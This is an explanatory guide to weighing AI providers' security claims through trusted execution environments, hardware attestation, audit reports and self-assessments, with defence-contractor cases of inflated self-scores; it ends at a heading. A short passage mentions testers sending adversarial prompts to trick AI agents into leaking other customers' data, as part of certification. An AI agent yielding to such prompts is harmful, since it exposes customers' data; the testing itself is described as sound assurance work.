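# Judging AI providers' security claims by independent audits and hardware guarantees

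## What providers claim and what kinds of evidence exist

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models as a service for others, whether or not it trained them. Customers send it prompts, which may contain source code, patient files or draft contracts, and it sends back answers. Providers say they keep this data private and their systems secure. Many also say their model weights are safe from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

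Outsiders can rarely check any of this themselves. Two kinds of evidence go beyond the provider's word. An independent body can examine the provider's security from the inside and report its findings, or a chip in the provider's machine can sign a statement of what software the machine is running. Neither kind covers everything that providers typically promise, so judging a claim starts with splitting it into parts and identifying which evidence could bear on each.

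Some large customers no longer rely on providers' promises about their data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy, and that Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. Kerner asks whether a provider's promise not to look at customers' data is enough, or whether customers need proof that it can't.

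### The parties and what each can see

Five parties matter for almost every claim: the customer, the provider, the cloud operator that runs the physical machines, the chip maker and the auditor.

The customer sees the least. It knows what it sent and received, and it can read any documents the provider publishes or shares.

In an ordinary AI service, the provider can see everything. Encryption protects a prompt while it crosses the network and while it is stored on a disk, but the model has to work on readable text. Kerner explains that the prompt is then unencrypted in memory. The host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with administrator rights can read it there. A promise not to train on the data doesn't remove this access. As heise online noted in *Confer*, the companies behind the common chatbots can still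 read users' chats if necessary.

The cloud operator is often a separate company with the same power over the machine. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, AWS, CoreWeave and Oracle among the company's suppliers, so a statement about OpenAI's own staff would not cover those firms' administrators. Cloud operators also know which vendors supplied the hardware, where each machine is and how new software reaches it. Customers can see little of this, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips.

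Hardware evidence depends on circuits the chip maker designs and keys it certifies, even though the chip maker doesn't need to handle prompts. Customers are better protected when the chip maker and the cloud operator are different firms, because the two would have to collude to deceive them. Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. Where they do, customers lose that protection.

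The auditor has access for a limited time to whatever the provider makes available, which may include internal records, system settings, source code and staff.

A real service can involve more firms than these. Meta hired the security company NCC Group to assess the AI message summaries in WhatsApp. NCC Group (2025) reports that Cloudflare keeps a log of the software Meta has approved for the service, and that Fastly relays traffic between users and Meta so that Meta does not learn users' network addresses.

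### Controls, self-reports and audits

A control is a measure meant to secure a system, such as an access rule, a log or a locked room. Meta, for instance, states that more than one person must review the software for its WhatsApp service before release. A copy of this rule would be evidence that it exists, but not that people followed it all last year.

A self-report is a statement about security controls that only the provider vouches for, such as a policy page or a completed security questionnaire. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and that its personnel cannot review the content. A footnote makes an exception for images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company retains for manual review and legally required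 reports. Customers can learn a good deal from the document about what OpenAI intends, but they cannot use it to check that OpenAI's servers behave accordingly.

Even an honest self-report can stop being true for reasons outside the provider's control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that a judge forced OpenAI to retain chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI also had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright dispute with the New York Times. A court can order a provider to keep data that it is able to keep, whatever its policy said when the customer signed up.

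In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a provider's controls using non-public evidence and gives its own conclusion. Access to that evidence distinguishes an audit from a review of the provider's website or a test of its public product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information cannot replace such access, because many security details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They add that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies' assessments of themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They find that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information. The audit document that business customers are most likely to see is the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's report on a company's security controls. Specialist firms such as NCC Group carry out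 narrower technical assessments of a single service.

### Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor or a virtual machine whose memory is encrypted and closed to the machine's operator. The chip decrypts data only inside itself, at the point of computation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, uses the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, under which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use or alter the code that processes it. Unauthorised parties include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the building. Confidential inference means running a model inside a TEE so that the operator cannot read the prompts or the answers. The same technique can hide the model's weights.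 *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, written by legal scholars for the Cross-Border Data Forum, calls this kind of protection "architectural rather than contractual", which fairly summarises how it differs from a retention policy.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, began offering confidential inference to business customers in September 2026, using Intel or AMD processors paired with Nvidia's graphics chips. OpenAI started testing a service called Private Inference with a few customers in November but had not yet disclosed how the service works or when it would launch, IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

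Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trusted chips by letting a server compute on data it never decrypts. However, *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a design for confidential inference on ordinary TEEs, describes cryptographic methods as still impractical for large models. The best public demonstration since then supports this. Bel-0, which the Belgian company Belfort released on 30 November 2026, runs a small model at about two tokens (word fragments) per second on eight top-end Nvidia chips. According to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, that is about 70 times slower than usual and costs more than 600 times as much. For now, a provider that wants to prove it cannot read prompts to a large model has to use TEEs.

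A TEE is of no use to a customer who cannot tell whether the provider is using one. Bursell gives an example in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. You ask someone to run your program inside a TEE because you do not trust him with it, and he tells you that he has done so. Since you do not trust him, you cannot rely on his answer either. Hardware attestation replaces his answer with a statement signed by the chip. The chip computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash that changes if the software loaded into the TEE changes. It signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. That key and the circuits around it are the root of trust, on which every later check depends. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, then compares the signed measurement with the expected one.

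A match shows only which program is running, and that program may still be a bad one. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash is meaningful only when it connects to something real, such as an audit or publication of the code. Providers can make this connection in two main ways. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same program, and so the same measurement. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of released software in which later changes or removals can be detected. The log stops an operator from running a malicious version and hiding the fact afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined the software.

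Providers' security pages may use "attestation" in either of two senses. Accountants call a SOC 2 report an attestation because it states an accounting firm's professional opinion on a company's controls. Engineers use the word for a chip's signed measurement. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines TEEs correctly but uses "attestation" more loosely, to mean assurance about such things as a model's fairness and robustness. When a provider advertises "attested" security, the customer should ask whether the attestation was signed by an accounting firm or by a key in a chip. It helps to call the accountants' document an audit report and to keep "hardware attestation" for the chip's signed measurement.

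### From a slogan to a claim that someone can check

AI providers now make very strong privacy claims. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, which announced a private chat mode in May 2026, says "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". A Cohere director made a similar claim to Kerner about Cohere, its cloud provider and whoever runs the cluster. Such claims become testable only once they specify what is protected (the asset), from whom (the attacker), on which machines and in which product (the systems), and from when until when (the period).

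Belfort's announcement shows why it matters which systems and what period a claim covers. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, writes under the heading "Nobody else can read your data" that only the user holds the key to the answer. Clubic reports that creating a set of keys takes an hour, so the public demonstration uses one set for everybody. Belfort stores that set and can read the conversations. The heading describes the method and may well be true of a later product, but it was false of the demonstration available that week. De Poorter warns that the preview is suitable only for test data.

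Meta's technical paper gives much of the detail missing from its slogan. It covers the systems of Private Processing, the TEE-based service behind these features. Web search is an exception to the data protection. When a response requires current information, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters, which leaves the TEE in plain text and passes through Meta's own infrastructure to a search company. Users can see these queries and turn the feature off. Meta considers attacks by insiders, suppliers and malicious users, but declares collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope. It has issued three versions of the paper in sixteen months, so readers have to know which one describes the service at a given date.

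"Nobody but you" is also the language of end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient of a message read it. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, conclude that TEEs do not meet that standard. The prompt is decrypted on someone else's computer, and the customer has to trust the maker of the chip that decrypts it.

### An example in five parts

Take a hypothetical provider that says "nobody but you can read your prompts". With the four gaps filled, the claim might run: during 2027, no employee of the provider or of its cloud operator, and no intruder who obtains such an employee's access, can read the text of prompts that business customers send to the provider's main programming interface, web search excluded. This is much better, but it is still several claims at once. For it to hold, five things must be true:

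- (a) The service decrypts prompts only in a machine that staff cannot read.
- (b) The software in that machine neither stores the prompts nor forwards them.
- (c) Nobody tampers with the machine physically.
- (d) Staff access and incident handling follow the stated policy.
- (e) All this stays true after the next update.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, so the evidence has to be sorted by part. For example, a flawless TEE may run a program that copies each prompt to a disk outside the TEE, or a technician may have wired a probe to the machine that runs a flawless program.

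| Sub-claim | Self-report | Third-party audit | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Decryption only in a machine staff cannot read | Describes the design | Can check that all production traffic goes to such machines | Direct evidence, for each machine the customer's software checks |
| (b) Software neither stores nor forwards prompts | Gives the policy and its exceptions | Can review the code and test the service | Identifies the software; its behaviour remains for a reviewer to establish |
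| (c) No physical tampering | Describes locks and guards | Can inspect the site and its records | Shows that the chip is genuine, with little on what surrounds it |
| (d) Staff access and incidents follow policy | Gives the policy | Main evidence: access records, incident files, interviews | None |
| (e) Still true after an update | Promises notice of changes | Can examine how the provider approves changes, but findings age | A fresh attestation identifies the new software |

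Hardware attestation is strongest as evidence for (a), the unreadable machine, provided the check happens at the right time. Meta's system produces a new certificate for each connection, and the user's device verifies it before sending any message. Kerner could not establish whether Cohere's verification happens once, when the machine starts, or on every request. If it happens only at the start, the customer has to assume that later prompts reach the machine that passed the check.

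Checking (b), what the software does with prompts, takes both attestation and audit. Meta makes its program files available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private. Cohere says it will open the source code of its whole serving stack so that auditors can confirm that the stack does not log or leak data, but this was still a plan in September 2026. Someone does have to read the code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes flaws that broke the service's privacy model. The firm's auditors found them before launch, and they have since been patched.

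Physical tampering, sub-claim (c), is where customers are most likely to overestimate the chip's protection. Meta acknowledges in its paper that neither the memory of its Nvidia chips nor the fast links between them are encrypted. The company argues that the packaging and the speed of the connections make interception hard, and beyond that it relies on guarding its data centres. An inspector would have to visit the sites to judge how well they are guarded.

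Sub-claim (d) concerns people, whom no measurement covers. It includes who may override a safeguard during an outage and who reads the content when a customer appeals a suspension. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, counts appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of these designs. An auditor can at least compare the written policy with the access records.

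Updates, sub-claim (e), undermine both kinds of evidence, though at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change. Attestation handles updates better because the customer's device can repeat it at every connection, but each release has a new measurement, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Meta releases a new base image for its TEEs every week. Devices accept only software that appears in Cloudflare's log and has not expired. Base images expire within weeks, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours. These rules keep old versions out and put every new version on record, but they don't ensure that anyone reviews a new version before it receives the first user's message.

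### What signed software logs cannot show

The example provider might offer a signed log, written by its own software, of every prompt handled and every action taken, which would be cheaper than any of this. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, examines such logs for AI agents. Each entry records an action, the person or rule that authorised it, the inputs and the outcome. The software chains the entries together cryptographically, so edits to old entries leave a trace. Sokolov considers these logs useful, and sufficient for many questions. An auditor can use them to reconstruct what the system reported at the time and to check whether each action carried a valid authorisation.

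The log is weak evidence because every field comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. Suppose an engineer at the example provider replaces the approved program with one that sends a copy of each prompt elsewhere. The new program writes the approved version number into the log, leaves out the copying, and signs the entry with the same key as before. The entry is false from the start, but the signature is valid and the chain is unbroken because nobody altered the entry afterwards. A signature proves that a holder of the key produced the record, but it doesn't show which program held the key.

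Sokolov compares such a log to an aircraft crew's written log, and hardware attestation to the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. Accident investigators need both, because the recorder does not show who authorised what. To combine them, Sokolov had a security chip sign a single statement containing the measurements of the machine and its model, a hash of the log entry's outcome, and a new random number from the verifier. The verifier accepted the statement from an unaltered machine. When Sokolov changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature was still valid, but the verifier detected the mismatch. The verifier also rejected an old statement sent in answer to a new random number, and a forged log outcome attached to a genuine statement.

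The experiment used a software emulation of the chip and a made-up value in place of a real model's measurement, so it showed that the protocol works but did not test the strength of any actual hardware. Measuring the model itself, as distinct from the software that starts the machine, is an engineering step that not all deployments take today. Sokolov concedes that with a real chip, the customer would no longer have to trust the provider's software but would have to trust the chip maker's certificates and the independence of whoever checks them.

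## Compare what providers report with what outside checks find

A provider's own report is usually the first evidence a customer gets about its security, and often the only evidence. How far a customer should rely on it depends on how often outside checks find such reports wrong. Few such comparisons exist for AI companies. American defence contractors are a better test, because they scored their own security against a fixed list of requirements and government assessors later inspected some of them against the same list.

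### Policy pages, surveys and questionnaires

A provider chooses which subjects its policy page covers and how to word them. OpenAI, for example, is fairly careful in its promise of zero data retention and states the exception in a footnote. But readers are still unlikely to notice a subject that such a page leaves out.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), based partly on a survey whose questions the companies don't choose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the summer edition, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Readers can see which companies didn't respond, but the answers are still self-reported.

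A standard questionnaire goes further, because every provider answers the same questions. For AI services, the main example is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ. The provider describes how its service implements the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures, and the alliance lists the result in a public registry. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this happens "without a third-party audit". Independent certification belongs to a higher level of the scheme.

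A provider can also have its answers graded by Valid-AI-ted, a service the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in November 2025. An AI system scores the completed questionnaire on completeness, clarity and "governance maturity", and a passing score earns a badge in the registry.

The software grades what the provider wrote. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether administrators need a second factor, such as a hardware key, to log in. One provider describes its policy in detail, including the responsible manager and the review schedule, but it exempted a group of engineers last spring and forgot about it. Another enforces the rule for everybody and just answers "yes". The first provider would probably score higher because its answer is clearer and more complete. Someone would need access to the login settings to find the exemption.

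The badge is still useful because it should weed out blank and evasive answers, and specific answers are easier to check later. But its name and the phrase "automated validation" could lead buyers to think that somebody has validated the provider's security, when the badge shows only that the provider filled in the form well.

### What inspectors found at defence contractors

The list for defence contractors is NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements from the US standards institute for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Defence contracts have generally required all 110 since the end of 2017. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses up to five for each requirement it misses, depending on how serious the gap is, so a score can fall as low as −203.

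The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a confidence level of "Low" to a company's self-assessment because the company generated the score itself. A higher confidence level requires an assessment by government personnel.

Most companies fell short in those assessments. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that government assessors examined 110 companies in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and about 16% showed that they met every requirement. By October 2021, after more assessments, the share was about 22%. The director of the assessment centre later gave a similar figure in *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*, an article in README, a magazine run by a security vendor. He said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors assessed over three years had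 failed to implement baseline controls.

These failure rates don't show how far companies fell short. GAO's figure counts a company that met 109 of 110 requirements as a failure, just like one that met almost none. Neither source gives the companies' self-scores, so the average gap between self-score and inspection is unknown. The sample may also be atypical. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026), a podcast by a compliance vendor, says that perfect self-scores attracted government inspections. If so, doubtful claims were overrepresented among the inspected companies.

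Many contractors also gave themselves poor scores. MeriTalk's *Study* (2026) describes an annual survey, commissioned by a company that sells compliance services, in which the average self-score was −25 in 2022 and still negative in 2024, then rose to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Over the last two of those years, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 65%. This drop in confidence makes the rising average weak evidence that security improved.

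The failures were mostly in ordinary controls. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), a set of slides by two of the government's assessors, lists the ten requirements that companies failed most often. Certified encryption comes first and multifactor login second. The list also includes fixing known flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities, reviewing logs and rehearsing incident response.

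### Two false scores

The gap can be large in individual cases. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, the consultant found that the company had not implemented 78% of the required measures. MORSECORP left the old score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

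The company admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. The act lets private parties sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower's share was $851,000.

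LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself the maximum security score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024, 280 points lower on a scale that spans 313. The Justice Department alleges in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* that required controls were missing from May 2021, before the company filed its perfect score, so a decline in security after 2021 may not explain the whole gap. LOGZONE settled in June 2026 without admitting liability, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

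Other settlements concern broader statements of compliance. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* cites Centene and its subsidiary Health Net, which denied the allegations but paid about $11.25 million in 2025 to settle a case involving a different federal standard. That case didn't involve a numerical score, so it shows the legal risk of a false assurance but doesn't help measure the gap between what providers report and what outside checks find.

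### What carries over to AI providers

The basic lesson also applies to AI providers. A company can misjudge its own security by almost the full range of the scale, and its customer cannot tell from the score. An AI provider's promises also depend on the controls that contractors failed. For example, a provider that does not review its access logs has little basis for saying that no employee read a customer's prompts.

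The defence contractors' failure rate can't be applied to large AI companies. According to GAO, about three-quarters of the defence industry's companies are small businesses, and some of them lack staff who can interpret the requirements. A large AI company has a security department, but its systems change much faster, and NIST SP 800-171 was not written to protect model weights. It is hard to say whether these differences make its self-reports more or less accurate than a contractor's.

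AI customers also lack the access that let the Pentagon find the gap. Under the defence clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), contractors must give government assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff. The clause has since been renumbered, and Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes* reports that a 2026 overhaul left these government assessments unchanged. An ordinary customer of an AI provider has no such right unless it negotiates one. An AI provider that sells to the federal government risks liability under the False Claims Act. The Act does not help in a purely private sale, so the customer must rely on its contract or on laws against misleading business practices.

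### What outsiders could confirm about AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is among the broadest outside comparisons of AI companies, but it confirms little about their security. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the survey answers. None of the indicators is named for information security. The closest are user privacy and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, but that grade does not measure how well the company protects customer data or model weights.

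The index is more informative about outside audits, mainly about how few the companies have committed to. Its reviewers could confirm that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. They found that these frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". They credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, and recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up ways to audit its framework. These commitments cover future conduct, and the index's method could not show whether a company followed a given access rule last year, because checking that requires internal records.

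Access to such records can change an assessment. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report. The reviewers thought less of one of the company's safeguards after seeing material that the public version left out.

### Error, selective wording and deceit

When an outside check contradicts a company's self-report, the company may often have made an honest mistake. Security requirements leave room for interpretation, and assessment firms told GAO that two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The most common failure on Henderson and Spence's list, for example, involves a requirement to use encryption software that has passed a federal validation programme. A company that encrypts everything with unvalidated software fails this requirement but could easily believe that it passes.

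A provider's confidence is a poor guide to whether its security claims are correct. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* covers a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, in which 96% of contractors were confident that their self-score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. Contractors who called themselves "very confident" did no better than those who were "somewhat confident" when Kiteworks tested their understanding of a recent rule change.

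Selective wording is harder to catch because each sentence may be true. "We encrypt customer data" can be accurate for disks and network connections while prompts remain readable in memory. A provider can say it commits to independent audits before any auditor has visited. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a related problem at Meta. The company's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but they judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Asking which asset, attacker, systems and period a statement covers will expose much of this selective wording, but answers about what a provider does in practice still need checking.

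Reporting a wrong score is deceitful only if the company knows it is wrong. MORSECORP's score of 104 might have begun as a mistake, but after July 2022 the company had the consultant's lower result and left the old score in place. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct a self-score after a lower outside result. But a settlement under the act does not establish that anyone set out to deceive, because the act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth.

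A customer usually can't tell from one false answer on a questionnaire which of these caused it. It can help to ask for the date and result of the last outside assessment, and for any changes the provider then made to its own statements. An honest provider that made a mistake should have a correction to show. Because a dishonest provider can forge the assessment too, the customer has reason to check the auditor as well as the report.

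### Why self-reports are still worth having

Outside checks are slow and expensive. GAO reports that the Pentagon estimated that calculating and submitting a self-assessment takes 45 minutes and costs about $74. Industry objected that this left out the work of checking the answers, and it surely did. But the Pentagon estimated that supporting an outside assessment takes 420 hours of labour, and one company said that a government assessment had taken it 3,600 hours. There may also be too few assessors. The defence industry has about 200,000 companies, and GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors.

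Pentagon policy has shifted between self-assessment and outside checks. In 2019 the Pentagon announced a certification programme to move away from what the Federal Register (2024) calls a "self-attestation" model of security. In July 2026 it suspended the part that would have expanded mandatory third-party assessments, citing costs. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports the estimates behind the decision. Each certification would cost a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. These figures suggest that much of the expense comes from meeting the requirements, whoever checks them. The Pentagon's chief information officer also objected that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security".

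The Cyber AB, which accredits the programme's assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had already failed and that nothing could replace third-party verification. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in saying so, though the inspection results give its claim some support. Self-reports can still be useful. For a low-risk purchase, the sum at stake may not justify more than a completed questionnaire, and for a larger one the questionnaire gives the auditor specific statements to test.

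A written self-report also gives the customer a specific claim to hold the provider to. MORSECORP had filed a number, and the whistleblower had a financial reason to come forward. The threat of such a case deters false reports only weakly. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP settlement as only the ninth since the government began its campaign against false cybersecurity claims in 2021. README also quotes a lawyer, Robert Metzger, who considers the False Claims Act a poor tool for enforcing security rules because it rewards whistleblowers who may be acting for money.

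A private customer can recreate part of the arrangement by contract. It can attach the completed questionnaire to the agreement, make the answers binding statements as of a given date, and require the provider to promptly correct any answer that an outside assessment contradicts.

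## Read an audit report for what it covers

An outside assessment can confirm or correct a provider's statements only on the points the assessor examined. Providers usually advertise the result with a logo and a short label, such as "SOC 2 Type II" or "ISO 27001 certified", and send the full document only on request. Customers need that document because the logo and label don't show which systems and controls the assessor examined or what months the assessment covered. The first step in reading it is to identify what kind of document it is.

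### What each document certifies

Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report. The firm assesses a company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. An AI provider can therefore leave out confidentiality, the category most relevant to a promise about prompts, and still advertise a SOC 2 report.

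The reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Suppose a provider requires a manager to approve each engineer's access to stored prompts. For Type I, the auditor reads the rule and checks that an approval process exists. For Type II, the auditor also tests whether people followed the rule, by picking a sample of engineers who received access during the period and looking for each approval. Some providers publish a SOC 3 report, a summary for the general public that leaves out the individual tests and their results.

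ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to find and treat security risks. A certification body audits this system and issues a certificate, normally for three years, with a shorter visit each year. The certificate states its scope in a sentence or two. A separate Statement of Applicability lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls the company uses and why it left out the rest. Customers should ask for both documents. Together they show that the company manages risk in an organised way, but they contain no test results for individual controls.

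ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The certification body checks that the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own performance. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, describes it as focused on organisation-level governance. A provider with the certificate has people in charge of AI risk, but the auditor did not have to test whether the provider's staff can read users' prompts.

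In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into an agreed list of systems within an agreed time, then describe how far they got. There is no pass mark, and a short list of findings may mean either that the systems are strong or that the testers had only four days and one web address to test. The customer should look for the target list, the dates, whether the testers had login accounts or source code, and whether they checked the repairs afterward. A one-page letter usually leaves most of this out. The test is also weak evidence of protection against employees, because testers typically play an intruder, not an engineer who already has access.

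AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing files. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first accounting firm authorised to audit against the standard, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the detailed report. According to Sensiba, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC's tests include thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs written to make the agent misbehave. AIUC tests the agents again every quarter.

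In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The partners, who sell it, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 auditor examines how a company ran its controls in the past and may never send the product a hostile prompt. AIUC's testers do send hostile prompts, and they repeat the tests every quarter, which keeps the results fairly recent. If a provider makes a promise about prompts, AIUC's tests could show whether an outsider can trick an agent into revealing another customer's data, but whether an engineer can open the prompt store is mostly a matter for the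 SOC 2 auditor.

| Document | What the assessor concludes | Time covered | What a customer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Controls were suitably designed | One date | Evidence that anyone followed them |
| SOC 2 Type II | Controls were suitably designed and worked | A past period, up to about a year | Anything outside the described system |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company runs a security management system that meets the standard | Three years, with yearly visits | Results for individual controls |
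| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company runs an AI management system that meets the standard | Three years, with yearly visits | Tests of a particular model or agent |
| Penetration test | Testers found these ways in | Days or weeks | Assurance about systems and attackers outside the test |
| AIUC-1 | The named agent met the standard | Quarterly tests | Assurance about the provider's other agents |

### The opinion and management's assertion

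A full SOC 2 report can run to a hundred pages. The provider may share it only with readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so a customer normally signs a confidentiality agreement first. The parts come in a fairly standard order, and reading them in that order helps because each one narrows the meaning of the one before.

The auditor's opinion is a letter of a few pages that identifies the system, the type of report, the period and the categories, and then gives the conclusion. An unqualified, or "clean", opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls adequate in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor makes an exception for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems were too serious and widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The rest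 of a report with a qualified opinion may still be useful, for example if the problem concerned backups and the customer cares about staff access.

A more serious warning sign is an audit opinion that covers the wrong system or period. It may cover the provider's consumer app when the customer is buying the programming interface, or a period that ended fourteen months ago. Providers often address the time since then with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but they write and sign it themselves, so it is a self-report. Customers should also be wary of a provider that says an auditor certified its "compliance". SOC 2 examiners never use that term, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

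Management's assertion comes next and is usually a page or two long. In it, the company states that its description is accurate and that its controls worked, so this is also a self-report. The dates, categories and system name should match those in the opinion. If the auditor qualified the opinion over access reviews but management asserts without reservation that all controls worked, they disagree about the facts, and the customer should ask why.

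### The system description

The company also writes the system description, which covers the services, infrastructure, software, staff and data, along with significant incidents and changes during the period. Most readers skim it, which is a mistake because the audit excludes anything outside the description.

The list of commitments to customers deserves the closest reading. The auditor concludes that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met these commitments, judged against the criteria. A provider might state on its home page that "nobody but you can read your prompts", while the description lists a commitment to "protect customer data from unauthorised access". An employee who reads prompts with a manager's permission would break the first promise but not the second. The auditor can issue a clean opinion without considering the sentence on the home page.

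A description that would fit any software company is a bad sign. An AI provider's description should say where the models run, where prompts and answers are stored, who reviews content that safety filters flag, and whether any of this data is used for training. In the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, suggests asking whether the report is tailored to the system, whether the controls reflect the industry's risks, and whether the tests suit the controls. It is also a bad sign if the report omits an incident that the press covered during the audit period. The incident may have fallen below the threshold for disclosure or outside the system, and the provider should be able to explain which.

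The requirements for a description may soon change. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the AICPA asked for comments in November on new criteria for this part of the report.

### Tests and exceptions

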